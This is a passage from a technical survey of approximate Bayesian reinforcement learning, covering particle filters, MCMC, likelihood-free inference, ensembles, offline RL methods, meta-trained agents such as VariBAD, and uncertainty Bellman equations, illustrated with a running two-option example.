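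Wrong weights cause a fairly small error. The value of a fixed plan is linear in the belief and, with rewards between 0 and 1, lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Moving a total probability of δ to the wrong models therefore changes the Bayes-adaptive value by at most δ/(1−γ). If θ = 1 had a weight of 0.2 in the list instead of 0.5, this limit would be 3, and the unknown option's value would fall by 1.38, from 7.7 to 6.32.

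Errors in the models themselves can cost more. Dimitrakakis considers a model whose expected rewards are within ε of the true ones and whose transition probabilities, for each state and action, differ from the true ones by at most ε in total. For any policy π, the values in the two models then satisfy

max_s |V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ ε/(1−γ)²

The proof subtracts one Bellman equation from the other:

V − V̂ = (R − R̂) + γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂)

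The reward term is at most ε. The transition term is at most γε/(1−γ), because no value exceeds 1/(1−γ). These two terms sum to at most ε/(1−γ). The last term is at most γ times the largest error, so the largest error is at most ε/(1−γ)².

With γ = 0.9 the bound is 100ε, and with γ = 0.99 it is 10,000ε. Actual errors can come fairly close to the bound. For example, a process that gives a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 10 when γ = 0.9. Under a model with a 0.5% chance of the process ending after each step, ε is 0.01 and the value is 9.57, an error of 0.43 compared with a bound of 1. The same argument applies to Bayes-adaptive values if the predictive probabilities are within ε after every possible history. Since the two options differ in value by only 0.17, the bound guarantees the right choice only if ε is below 0.00085.

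### Weighted particles

A particle filter takes a set of models drawn from the prior and changes only their weights. Each weighted model is called a particle. After each observation, the agent uses the likelihood function to update the weights by Bayes' rule, as BAFA does for its sampled models.

Particles are most useful for the part of a belief that has no formula. In *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012), the agent does not know which variables influence each other, so each particle is a possible graph of influences with its own Dirichlet counts. The agent updates the counts exactly and reweights each graph by the probability that graph gave to the observed transition. In *On-Robot Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2023), each particle contains a possible physical state and the weights of neural networks that model the unknown parts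 of the robot's dynamics and observations. The tree search starts each simulation from a randomly chosen particle, much as BAMCP does from a draw of θ.

The main weakness of a weighted-particle approximation is degeneracy, in which a few particles end up with almost all the weight. For example, an option's success probability might have a uniform prior. After 300 successes and 100 failures, 100 particles drawn from that prior are only about as informative as eight independent posterior draws, because most lie too far from 0.75 to receive much weight. With ten such independent parameters, an agent would need more than 10^11 particles to match one independent posterior draw.

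*Discriminative Particle Filter Reinforcement Learning for Complex Partial Observations* (2020) describes resampling, the usual approach for hidden physical states. The filter draws a new set of particles in proportion to their weights, so likely ones appear several times. Random motion soon separates the copies of a physical state, but model parameters never change, so copies of θ stay identical and resampling alone adds no new candidates.

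Even a perfect set of particles does not ensure good decisions. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) analyses an agent that learns a model, represents its current belief with particles, and looks ahead from each particle as if it knew the state. This takes less computation than planning over future sets of J particles, which requires on the order of J simulator calls at every node. The paper divides the agent's regret into errors from model estimation, the particles, random simulation and the QMDP-style assumption that the state becomes known. In the two-option problem, the error from that assumption would remain even with infinitely many particles, because the averaged values rank the sure option first.

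### Markov chain and sequential Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo finds new candidates by moving through the space of models. It needs the prior b₀ and the likelihood L of all the data so far, but not the integral. From the current θ, the chain proposes a nearby θ* and, if proposals are symmetric, moves there with probability

min(1, b₀(θ*)L(θ*) / (b₀(θ)L(θ)))

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm uses the ratio of two models' posterior densities, so the normalising integral cancels. It produces a long sequence of models that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. However, neighbouring models in the sequence resemble each other, and the chain may take very long to cross from one peak of the posterior to another. If it has visited only models in which an option never yields a reward, the resulting action value is the same as a plug-in value based on one of them.

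A learning agent would have to run a new Markov chain after every observation. Sequential Monte Carlo instead updates a set of particles and moves each one slightly. *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (Masini, Viscardi and Baccini, 2026) builds on a version called iterated batch importance sampling (IBIS), which Chopin introduced in 2002. IBIS reweights the particles by the probability of the new observation, resamples them, and then applies a Markov chain step to each, which separates the copies made by resampling. The acceptance probability in this step must include the likelihood of all the data. The 2026 paper's listing of IBIS omits this factor, and without it the step would move the particles back towards the prior.

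### Inference without a likelihood

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) requires only a prior, a simulator and a measure of distance between histories. The simplest version draws θ from the prior, simulates a history and keeps θ if the simulated history is within a tolerance of the observed one. For a single payment from the unknown option, this method is exact, since a payment of 1 leaves only draws with θ = 1. Simulations rarely match longer observed histories exactly. With a uniform prior on a success probability, only one simulation in 401 has the same number of successes in 400 trials as the real data, and far fewer have the same sequence.

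LF-IBIS (likelihood-free IBIS) combines ABC with IBIS. Each particle carries several simulated histories, and the closeness of these histories to the observed one replaces the likelihood. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm extends every simulated history by one step and reweights the particles. Between observations it tightens the tolerance. It also computes an optimal policy for each particle, so the particles represent uncertainty about what to do as well as about θ. Masini and colleagues prove that the weights approach the exact ones as the tolerance goes to zero and the number of simulated histories per particle grows.

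One test of LF-IBIS used a simulated clinical trial with 48 patients, in which the probability of remission was 0.8 with treatment and 0.3 without. Side effects reduced the reward of treatment by 0.2 in 70% of cases. With uniform priors, the exact posterior is a pair of Beta distributions, so the approximation could be checked against it. LF-IBIS came close using 50,000 particles with 50 histories each, and took 23 or 29 minutes depending on how it chose the tolerance. Simple ABC kept 4,936 of three million draws. With normal priors on transformed parameters, the posterior has no exact formula, and LF-IBIS took about 35 minutes.

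The LF-IBIS posteriors were slightly too narrow. Masini and colleagues attribute this to processing patients one at a time, but exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in sequence, so the extra narrowness must come from the approximation. An agent whose posterior is too narrow undervalues exploration. In the main tests, the policy stayed fixed while the data arrived, so they measure the accuracy of the posterior more than the quality of decisions.

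### Laplace and variational approximations

For neural networks, fitting a simple distribution to the posterior and sampling from it often takes less computation than sampling from the posterior directly. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution using the curvature of the log posterior at the trained network's weights. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) explains that this approximation comes from a second-order expansion of the log posterior. The normal distribution is centred on the most probable θ, and its variance is smaller when the posterior has a sharper peak.

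The Laplace approximation is least reliable when data are scarce, which is also when the agent most needs an accurate estimate of its uncertainty. For a Beta(301,101) posterior, the approximation has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.0217, close to the exact values of 0.749 and 0.0216. For Beta(4,2), its mean is 0.75, while the exact mean is 0.667, and it puts 12% of its probability on impossible success rates above 1.

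Variational inference takes a prior, a likelihood and a family of distributions q, such as independent normal distributions for all the weights. It returns the member of the family that maximises

E_q[log L(θ)] − KL(q ‖ b₀)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much q differs from the prior. This is equivalent to minimising the divergence from q to the true posterior, which heavily penalises q for covering regions where the posterior is close to zero. If the posterior has two narrow peaks, a single normal distribution will usually settle on one and ignore the other. For the unknown option, this would mean a value near 10 or near 5.4, with no sign that the other was equally likely. More draws from q would not correct this error.

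### Ensembles of learned models

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The planner treats them as equally likely draws of θ. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of climate forecasting, describes an ensemble as a set of point masses at peaks of the posterior. Adding more networks does not make the ensemble converge to the true posterior, but in practice ensembles have outperformed variational methods because they cover several peaks. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* disputes the common description of ensembles as non-Bayesian and argues that they implicitly use a very flexible variational posterior.

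Weighting the networks equally is also an assumption. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) points out that the peaks may have very different probabilities, and that several networks may end up at the same peak. If training led to θ = 1 four times out of five when the correct probability of that value was one half, adding networks would only make the ensemble's average converge to 0.8.

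Small ensembles can fail even if every member is an exact posterior draw. In the two-option problem, five independent draws of θ all agree 6.25% of the time. If all five have θ = 1, the planner overvalues the unknown option but still makes the right choice. If it then receives a payment of 0, every model in the ensemble has posterior probability zero. If all five have θ = 0, the planner values the unknown option at 5.4 and the sure option at 6, so it never tries the unknown option or discovers its mistake. It earns 6 when 7.7 is available on average. Posterior sampling would recover because it draws θ again, which a fixed ensemble does not do.

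Ten draws reduce the chance that none has θ = 1 to about one in a thousand, but rare possibilities need a larger ensemble. If there were a 5% chance that the unknown option paid 10 at every step, and it otherwise paid nothing, trying it would be worth 10.13. Five draws would miss the good case 77% of the time, and 100 draws 0.6% of the time.

Published advice on ensemble size varies. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used five to ten networks and reported no appreciable gain from more. Its tasks involved exploration, where new data can correct a poor ensemble, which isn't possible when an agent has to learn from old data.

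### Why a policy learned from old data should adapt

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, such as a robot's past logs, with no further access to the environment. It is the main test bed for approximate posteriors because the posterior stays wide for actions that are rare in the data. Most offline methods penalise these actions.

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that policies need to be adaptive as well as cautious. After training, the agent acts in an environment whose θ it does not know, so maximising expected reward over the posterior is a Bayes-adaptive problem. They prove that the best policy generally has to react to what it observes, and that the best fixed policy can be far worse. In one example, a driver has good data on the main roads but poor data on a possible shortcut. A cautious policy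 never takes the shortcut, while an adaptive one tries it and turns back if traffic is bad.

In another example, an agent has to leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked, and a picture indicates which one. If the agent assigns the doors probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a fixed policy that always tries the most likely door gets out 40% of the time. An adaptive policy tries another door when one doesn't open, so it always gets out if it has time to try all four.

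APE-V, an algorithm by Ghosh and colleagues, uses an ensemble of action-value functions instead of models. It reduces the weight of functions that predict the observed rewards and later values badly, and the policy receives these weights as an input. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new ones, compared with 75% for a cautious version. After training on 200, it solved 31%, compared with 23% for the cautious version. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, "relatively minor", probably because those datasets rarely leave several distinct hypotheses open.

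### Three ways to use an ensemble

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the Bayes-adaptive calculation. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 networks and weights them equally. It picks one network for each imagined episode and keeps it throughout, while a policy with memory learns to act well without receiving the network's identity as input. Picking a new network at every step would amount to planning in the mean model.

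Without a penalty, such agents tend to overestimate values. An imagined episode of H steps ends with an estimate of all later rewards, which is weighted by γ^H and is usually the least reliable part of the calculation. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.90 after ten steps and 0.08 after 256. NEUBAY therefore plans for hundreds of steps, stopping only when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Stopping at the 90th percentile of the differences in the dataset instead reduced the average score on D4RL's robot-locomotion tasks from 80.1 to 22.5, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Larger ensembles also scored higher, averaging 65.9 with five networks, 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100.

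*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) introduces PhyB, a method that gives more weight to models that predict lower future value. PhyB draws ten models from a larger pool and, for each state and action, keeps the five with the lowest predictions. It weights each of those five in proportion to exp(−q_i/λ), where q_i is model i's prediction and λ is a constant. Because the weights depend on the predicted value as well as on the data, they are not an ordinary posterior. If five of the ten models had θ = 1 and five had θ = 0, an agent using this rule would keep only the models with θ = 0 and never try the unknown option.

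A theorem bounds the error from using only a few models, but the bound contains the same factor of 1/(1−γ)² as before. With 100 state-action pairs, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and equal weights, the bound at 95% confidence is about 164, although values can only lie between −10 and 10. In the paper's tests on three datasets, keeping all five models from a set of five scored higher than keeping five of ten, so the extra caution did not help in those tests. Lin and colleagues report a score of 101.6 on a task of selling currency at a changing exchange rate. Two older methods scored 100.4 and 99.6, but these differences are well within the variation between runs.

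*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* weights ten models by their agreement with the current action values. The weight is proportional to exp(−βF), where F is a model's average squared error in the Bellman equation and β is a constant. A model can therefore gain weight by agreeing with a mistaken value estimate. The method, PSPO, has no penalty for uncertainty, but it limits how far the policy can move from the behaviour in the dataset. With β = 1, the weights were equivalent to an equal split among 1.3 to 7.5 models. Weighting all ten models equally reduced the score on one dataset by 68%, and removing the policy limit reduced the score on another by 79%.

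PhyB averaged 91.0 and PSPO 91.2 over the same 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 88.2 for the best earlier method in either comparison. The PSPO paper calls its lead statistically significant at the 5% level, but this holds only for a one-sided test, since a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.06. The table gives averages over the twelve of these datasets that NEUBAY used.

| Method | Models and weights | Model in imagined experience | Source of caution | Average score |
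|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUBAY | 100, equal | Same for a whole episode | Episodes stop where models disagree | 80.1 |
| PhyB | Lowest-valued 5 of 10 | New at every step | Weights favour bad outcomes | 81.7 |
| PSPO | 10, by agreement with current values | New at every step | Policy stays near the dataset's behaviour | 84.0 |

The methods also differ in their networks, training and tuning, so differences in their scores cannot be attributed to the posteriors alone. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing in the true environment, which is common but impossible for a real offline agent.

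### Averaging or penalising uncertain actions

Averaging is easier to justify when the agent can try an action, see the result and recover. Ni and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-armed bandit. The dataset covers only one arm, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. An agent heavily penalised for uncertainty always plays that arm. The Bayesian agent tries the other arm and keeps playing it if it is better. It collects much more reward than the penalised agent in that case, and slightly less otherwise.

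In the two-option problem, a penalty of λ times the standard deviation would subtract 0.5λ from every payment of the unknown option. If the penalty still applies after the agent sees the result, trying the option is worth 7.7 − 2.75λ. The agent therefore does not try it when λ exceeds about 0.62, and earns 6.

Penalties can protect against a bad posterior. A policy optimised in learned models tends to choose actions whose value the models overestimate, and averaging over the models helps only if some of them disagree. A mistake may also be impossible to undo. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one dataset for the hopper, a one-legged robot that can fall over. Across all twelve locomotion datasets, however, a small penalty made almost no difference to the average score, and the largest penalty reduced it to 57.4. In four tasks where a robot ant must navigate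 a maze, even the smallest penalty reduced the average score from 43.2 to 5.0.

Coverage explains part of this pattern. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality ones with moderate coverage, but only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. When coverage is narrow, the models have to extrapolate for almost every new action, and their disagreement may be a poor measure of their error.

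These benchmarks give agents little opportunity to benefit from adapting. Removing NEUBAY's memory reduced its average score on the D4RL locomotion tasks only from 80.1 to 75.8, and on a similar benchmark, NeoRL, the version without memory did slightly better. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that offline training should prepare an agent to keep learning, with the offline posterior as the prior for that later learning. They accept that moderate caution may still be necessary. Because exact inference over MDPs is typically intractable, they also call for making approximations such as ensembles more scalable and reliable. To measure adaptation, they propose giving each agent several episodes in the same unfamiliar environment, letting it remember earlier episodes, and counting the reward from all of them.

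## Networks trained across many tasks

NEUBAY trains a policy with memory on episodes generated by learned models. If a simulator can generate as many tasks as needed, similar training can replace most explicit inference and planning. The training program draws θ from the prior, lets a network act in that MDP, adjusts its weights to increase reward, and repeats with a new θ. The network receives the history of states, actions and rewards, but not θ. After training, the weights stay fixed and choosing an action takes one quick pass through the network. This is called amortisation because one computationally intensive training run replaces a separate calculation for every history. It is a form of meta-learning, which means training a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly.

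### What the network learns to output

The simplest case is prediction. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, consider a network that assigns a probability f(τ) to each sequence of observations τ and has a loss of −log f(τ). Write b₀ for the prior. The average loss over sampled tasks is

Σ_θ b₀(θ) Σ_τ P_θ(τ) [−log f(τ)] = −Σ_τ P(τ) log f(τ), where P(τ) = Σ_θ b₀(θ) P_θ(τ)

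The loss is smallest when f equals P, the average of the predictions under each θ. Conditioning P on the observations so far gives the posterior predictive probability of the next one, so a network with the lowest possible loss predicts according to Bayes' rule. In the two-option problem, it would assign probability 1/2 to the unknown option's first payment being 1, then predict that every later payment will equal the first.

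Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses of a coin with unknown bias. The network updates an internal memory after each toss. An exact predictor can simply count heads and tails, which reduces the 2,047 possible sequences of up to ten tosses to 66 states. These states form a grid of head and tail counts, and the trained network's memory states formed a similar grid.

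When the network chooses actions, the result depends on what it was trained to reproduce. The table lists three possible training targets for the two-option problem.

| Training target | Output before any trial | Value of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best action for the drawn θ | Each option with probability 1/2 | 7.55 |
| Q*_θ for the drawn θ | 7.7 for the unknown option, 7.8 for the sure one | 6 |
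| The network's own return, while its policy improves | 7.7 for the unknown option, 7.53 for the sure one | 7.7 |

All three average over the correct posterior, for the same reason that one draw at the root is enough in BAMCP. The first averages the choices of an agent that knows θ, which reproduces posterior sampling. The second averages that agent's values, which gives the posterior mean of the optimal values. Only the third averages the returns of an agent that has to learn θ from its own actions. Ortega and colleagues consider training this third kind of network much harder than imitation, because no one can supply the Bayes-optimal actions as examples. Training must estimate the value of the current policy and improve the policy at the same time.

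### What "in the limit" assumes

The average return over sampled tasks estimates expected return under the prior, which the Bayes-optimal policy maximises. A network that reads the whole history should therefore approach that policy, but only if the network can represent it and training uses enough tasks and reaches the best possible weights.

The network also needs enough memory. If it stores only whether the unknown option has ever yielded a reward of 1, it cannot distinguish an untried option from one that has yielded 0. Its best policy is then to try the option on about 18% of steps until it yields 1, which has a value of about 6.83 instead of 7.7.

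Training can also get stuck. Suppose a partly trained network always takes the sure option after the unknown option pays 0. After the unknown option pays 1, the network stays with it forever with probability x, and otherwise takes the sure option forever. Trying the unknown option is worth 5.9 + 1.8x, while never trying it is worth 6. Training therefore discourages the first try until x exceeds about 0.06, but the network cannot learn how to respond to a payment of 1 without trying the unknown option.

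### Tests against exact solutions

In an early test, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, 2020) trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all lasting 20 steps. They compared the networks with exact Bayesian predictors and with bandit policies based on the Gittins index. Across ten training runs per task, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayesian agents. The runs differed early in training but converged to the same behaviour. Over only 20 steps, the Gittins policies only approximate the Bayes-optimal ones, though probably closely.

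Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether the two kinds of agent performed the same computation. They trained a second network to translate one agent's memory states into the other's, and checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translating from the trained network to the Bayesian agent worked well, but the reverse was less accurate, probably because the network stores unnecessary detail, such as the difference between heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. Similarity between memory states is weak evidence of a shared computation on its own, because even untrained networks often scored well on it. Untrained networks probably keep a distinct trace of every history, from which the translator can recover the counts.

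These tasks were small enough to solve exactly. Mikulik and colleagues warn that on harder tasks, the network may be unable to implement the optimal policy, or training may not converge. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* traces the development of memory-based agents from RL², a recurrent agent introduced in 2016, to DeepMind's much larger Adaptive Agent. No exact solution is available for comparison at that scale.

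### VariBAD step by step

RL² learns from reward alone, so its memory has to discover for itself what to record about the task. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, add a separate training signal for the belief. Their method describes each task by a short vector m, called a latent variable because no one observes it, and has three parts:

1. The encoder, a recurrent network, reads the history and outputs a normal distribution q_t over m after t steps.
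2. The decoder takes a draw of m and predicts the next state and reward for each state and action.
3. The policy receives the current state and the mean and variance of q_t, and chooses an action.

The training objective, to be maximised, is

E_θ [ J + λ Σ_t ELBO_t ], where ELBO_t = E_{m∼q_t}[log p(τ | m)] − KL(q_t ‖ q_{t−1})

Here J is the policy's expected return, p(τ | m) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the states and rewards of the whole training run, and λ weights the prediction terms. The starting distribution is a standard normal. Each ELBO term resembles the variational objective for a single posterior, but one encoder handles every history and task. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues train the policy separately from the encoder and decoder, so they do not have to choose λ. They use the decoder only during training.

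The decoder has to predict the whole run, including steps the encoder has not yet seen. In the longer journal version of *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues (2021) tested alternatives on a grid with a hidden goal. When the decoder was trained to predict only past steps, the agent predicted almost no reward anywhere until it found the goal, because nothing penalised wrong predictions about unvisited cells. When the decoder was trained to predict only future steps, the agent predicted rewards in some cells it had already found empty. Training it to predict both gave a sensible belief, with no reward in visited cells and a possible reward in the others.

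### The gridworld comparison

In a 5 × 5 grid, an agent starts in a corner and receives 1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for each step elsewhere. After each 15-step episode it returns to the corner, and the goal stays in place. Zintgraf and colleagues compared VariBAD with a Bayes-optimal agent, posterior sampling and an agent that knew the goal's position. The Bayes-optimal agent matched the informed agent from the second episode, and VariBAD did so from the third, while posterior sampling needed six episodes. Posterior sampling walks straight to one possible goal position and then draws another, so it often crosses cells it has already searched, whereas VariBAD and the Bayes-optimal agent search systematically.

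VariBAD found the exact Bayes-optimal solution in only 4 of 20 training runs, and RL² in none, although both came close in average reward. In the exact solution, the cells left unsearched after the first episode all lie on a shortest path from the start, so the agent can finish the search in the second episode without a detour. The imperfect solutions left some unsearched cells off that path. Both agents were trained for four episodes per task. When Zintgraf and colleagues ran them for six, RL²'s performance dropped after the fourth episode, but VariBAD's did not.

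On simulated running robots, VariBAD and RL² were the only methods tested that adapted within the first episode. VariBAD did better than RL² on five of the six tasks and about as well on the other. On two of three robot-arm tasks, reaching a target and pushing an object, VariBAD succeeded every time, while earlier methods succeeded at most 48% and 87% of the time, respectively, after ten episodes. On the third, picking up and placing an object, it averaged 29%, about the same as the best earlier method. Fourteen of the 20 training runs on this task learned nothing, so the other six must have succeeded about 97% of the time. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that the failed runs explored too little during training to discover that adapting helps, which is the trap described above for the two-option problem.

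### Inferring only part of the model

Fellows and colleagues object that VariBAD is only partly Bayesian, because it infers a distribution over m but fits a single value for each of the decoder's weights. A fully Bayesian agent would be uncertain about all the parameters and average over them, so Fellows and colleagues conclude that VariBAD's policy is not Bayes-optimal even in the limit.

How strong this objection is depends on the training tasks. With unlimited tasks from the true prior, little relevant uncertainty remains about what all tasks have in common, so m only has to represent what differs between them. The policy can then be Bayes-optimal for that prior even if the encoder's output is not an accurate posterior, as long as the output preserves every difference between histories that affects the best action. In the two-option problem, a single number would be enough if it were 0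 before the first try, 1 after a payment of 1 and −1 after a payment of 0.

The objection is much stronger when there are few training tasks. With only five, there is a 3% chance that the unknown option gives a reward of 0 in all of them. The decoder would then predict a reward of 0 for that option in every task, and the policy would never try it. A Bayesian agent that was also uncertain about the decoder could still value finding out whether the reward is 0 in other tasks.

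If the vector m is too short, it cannot hold all the relevant information. Zintgraf and colleagues found that one or two dimensions were too few in the gridworld and a robot navigation task, while even several hundred reduced performance only slightly.

### Planning with a learned belief

VariBAD does not look ahead when it acts. VariBASeD, a 2026 method from de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, adds a planner based on sequential Monte Carlo. Here each particle is an imagined future, not a fixed candidate for θ. At every real step, the method works as follows:

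1. Start K particles from the current state and the encoder's current belief.
2. For each particle, draw an action from the policy, predict the reward and next state, and let the encoder update the belief.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by roughly exp(r + V′ − V), where r is the predicted reward and V and V′ are the estimated values before and after the step.
4. Resample the particles in proportion to their weights, and repeat to the chosen depth.

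The first actions of the surviving particles approximate a better policy, which the policy network then learns to imitate. The belief changes along each imagined future, so planning can account for the benefit of information. A correction to the weights compares the encoder's belief with a one-step Bayesian update, but it treats the encoder's previous belief as exact, so earlier errors can remain.

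Exponential weights can favour options with noisy rewards. In the two-option problem, a payment that is equally likely to be 1 or 0 has an average weight of (e + 1)/2, or about 1.86, while a sure 0.6 has a weight of about 1.82. A planner that used sampled payments would therefore choose the unknown option even on the last step, when information has no value. De Vries and colleagues recommend using the predicted mean reward instead, which gives the unknown option a weight of about 1.65.

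De Vries and colleagues tested VariBASeD on two kinds of task. In one, the agent has 20 attempts to find high values of an unknown wavy function. In the other, it searches a grid for a hidden goal over six episodes of ten steps each. Most agents took a few hours to train on a single consumer RTX 4080 graphics card. The paper reports the scores as learning curves over 30 training runs. On the grid, performance clearly improved when the planner went from 8 particles and one step to 32 particles and four steps. Because both settings changed together, the test does not separate their effects. On the function task, going from 8 to 32 particles at a depth of one step slightly reduced performance. They suggest that the smaller, noisier planner explored more during training.

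The only competing method was a version of RL², which did not learn either task. The paper acknowledges that poor tuning may be the reason, and RL² had come close to the Bayes-optimal solution on the similar grid in the VariBAD study. The experiments are evidence that more planning helps on the grid, but they do not show an advantage over a well-trained agent with memory.

### Tasks outside the training distribution

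Training across tasks requires a source of tasks, but Fellows and colleagues argue that in real applications it is generally impossible to specify in advance the dynamics of every environment the agent could meet. Researchers usually test on new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, so their tests do not reveal this problem.

The trained weights contain the prior, so changing the prior requires retraining. Suppose the unknown option gives a reward of 1 in only 10% of training tasks. The Bayes-optimal policy for that prior always takes the sure option, and so does a well-trained network. If the true frequency is one half, the network gets a total reward of 6, while the best policy would average 7.7. BAMCP could use the corrected prior in its next search.

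Histories that never occurred in training cause a further problem. If the unknown option pays 1 and then 0, the history has probability zero under the prior, and Bayes' rule gives no posterior. The network still chooses an action, but that action depends on how its weights extrapolate. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that when the real task is unlike the training tasks, VariBAD's encoder will make wrong inferences and its policy will be unable to interpret unfamiliar beliefs. Even a correct update from the encoder would therefore not guarantee a sensible action.

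Changing the length of the task can have similar effects. With the earlier Beta(1,1) belief, an agent should take a sure 0.58 if two steps remain, but try the uncertain option if three remain. Training a network only on two-step tasks does not teach it the three-step choice. In some examples from Mikulik and colleagues, networks trained on 20-step tasks still behaved well for 30 steps, but this cannot be relied on, since RL²'s performance on the grid declined after its fourth episode.

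Zintgraf and colleagues suggest keeping the decoder after training, because large prediction errors could be a sign that a task is unfamiliar. The agent could then train further or plan explicitly with the decoder. But these errors appear only after the agent has acted, which may be too late if the first mistake is irreversible.

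## Posterior distributions over the action values themselves

An agent with no set of training tasks can learn action values from its own experience and keep a probability distribution over them. A belief about θ already implies such a distribution, but some methods have no θ and place a prior directly on the action values. The agent then does not need to learn a model, but it never observes action values, so it has to infer them from rewards and estimates of later values. The meaning of the resulting distribution depends on how the agent makes that inference.

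A distribution over Q*_θ is also not enough to choose an action well. Its mean, the posterior mean of optimal values, ranks the sure option first. Most of the methods below therefore add a bonus for uncertainty or act on a random draw.

### Bayesian Q-learning

Bayesian Q-learning, the 1998 method of Dearden and colleagues, assumes that the discounted return after each action has a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The mean is the action value. The prior on the two unknowns is a normal-gamma distribution, which is conjugate for normal data. Its parameters include a prior mean μ₀ and a number λ that acts as a count of imaginary returns. After n returns with average M, the new mean is

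(λμ₀ + nM)/(λ + n)

and λ increases by n. The variance of the returns is aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of the belief about their mean is epistemic.

With μ₀ = 7.7 and λ = 1, a return of 10 from the unknown option raises its estimated value to 8.85. An agent with a belief about θ would know that the value is 10 as soon as it received a payment of 1. Bayesian Q-learning does not allow this inference, because its prior does not connect the first payment to later ones.

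A more serious problem is that complete returns are rarely available. The agent would have to wait for all later rewards, and its exploration would make the return differ from the optimal policy's. The method therefore uses a bootstrapped target, which is the observed reward plus the discounted estimate of the next state's value.

Suppose state A always leads to state B with no reward, and B is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 9 or 0, so its value has a standard deviation of 4.5. The agent passes through A 100 times, but each episode stops at B before any reward arrives. Moment updating, the simplest update in the 1998 paper, treats each target as a separate return with mean 4.5 and standard deviation 4.5. The standard deviation of the belief about A's value therefore falls to about 4.5/√100 = 0.45, although the agent has learned nothing about B.

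Dearden and colleagues also proposed mixture updating, which averages the posteriors that different possible returns would produce and fits a new normal-gamma distribution to the average. Mixture updating is more cautious but requires numerical integration, and it still treats the targets from repeated visits as independent.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

A posterior over the model avoids this false confidence. Each model drawn from it gives a fixed policy π its own action values, and the variance of these values measures the agent's uncertainty about them. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, bound this variance without drawing any models. Their equation is

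u(s,a) = ν(s,a) + Σ_s′,a′ P_b(s′ | s,a) π(a′ | s′) u(s′,a′)

where P_b is the posterior mean transition probability. The local uncertainty ν(s,a) is the posterior variance of the mean reward plus a term for the transition probabilities:

Q_max² Σ_s′ Var[P(s′ | s,a)] / P_b(s′ | s,a)

Here Q_max is the largest possible size of an action value. With discounting, the sum over later states is multiplied by γ². In the example above, the reward and transition at A are known, so A has no local uncertainty. The variance of its value is 0.81 × 25 = 20.25, which gives the correct standard deviation of 4.5 however often the agent visits A.

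The equation adds variances, whereas many exploration bonuses add standard deviations. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that gives one uncertain reward with an action that starts a chain of H rewards, each with 1/H of the variance. After n tries of each action, the two values are equally uncertain. Adding the standard deviations along the chain makes the second action's bonus √H times as large as the first's, or about 3.2 times for H = 10. In a simulation with H = 10 in which the first action was better, an agent using the equation learned this much sooner than one using bonuses that add standard deviations. When the same approach replaced the random exploration of DQN, DeepMind's Q-learning neural network for Atari games, scores improved on 51 of 57 games.

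The variance describes the value of one policy, so it depends on what the agent plans to do later. If the policy returns to the sure option whatever happens, the unknown option is worth 6.4 or 5.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the policy keeps the unknown option after a success, the option is worth 10 or 5.4, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The unknown option therefore looks less uncertain under a policy that ignores what the agent learns.

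If rewards are bounded and no state recurs within an episode, the solution u is never below the true posterior variance, but it can be far above it. Zhou and colleagues tightened the bound in 2020, and Luis and colleagues turned it into an equality in 2023. Suppose a prize of 100 requires two successes. The first has probability δ, either 0.6 or 0.7, and the second has probability β, either 0.4 or 0.5, with all four combinations equally likely. This setup reproduces the figures in the 2023 paper's toy example. For the 2018 equation, the table uses the smallest possible Q_max, 100.

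| Equation | Local uncertainty before first success | Local uncertainty before second success | Variance of starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donoghue and colleagues | 109.9 | 101.0 | 175.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5.1 | 25 | 21.3 |
| Luis and colleagues | −0.6 | 25 | 15.7 |

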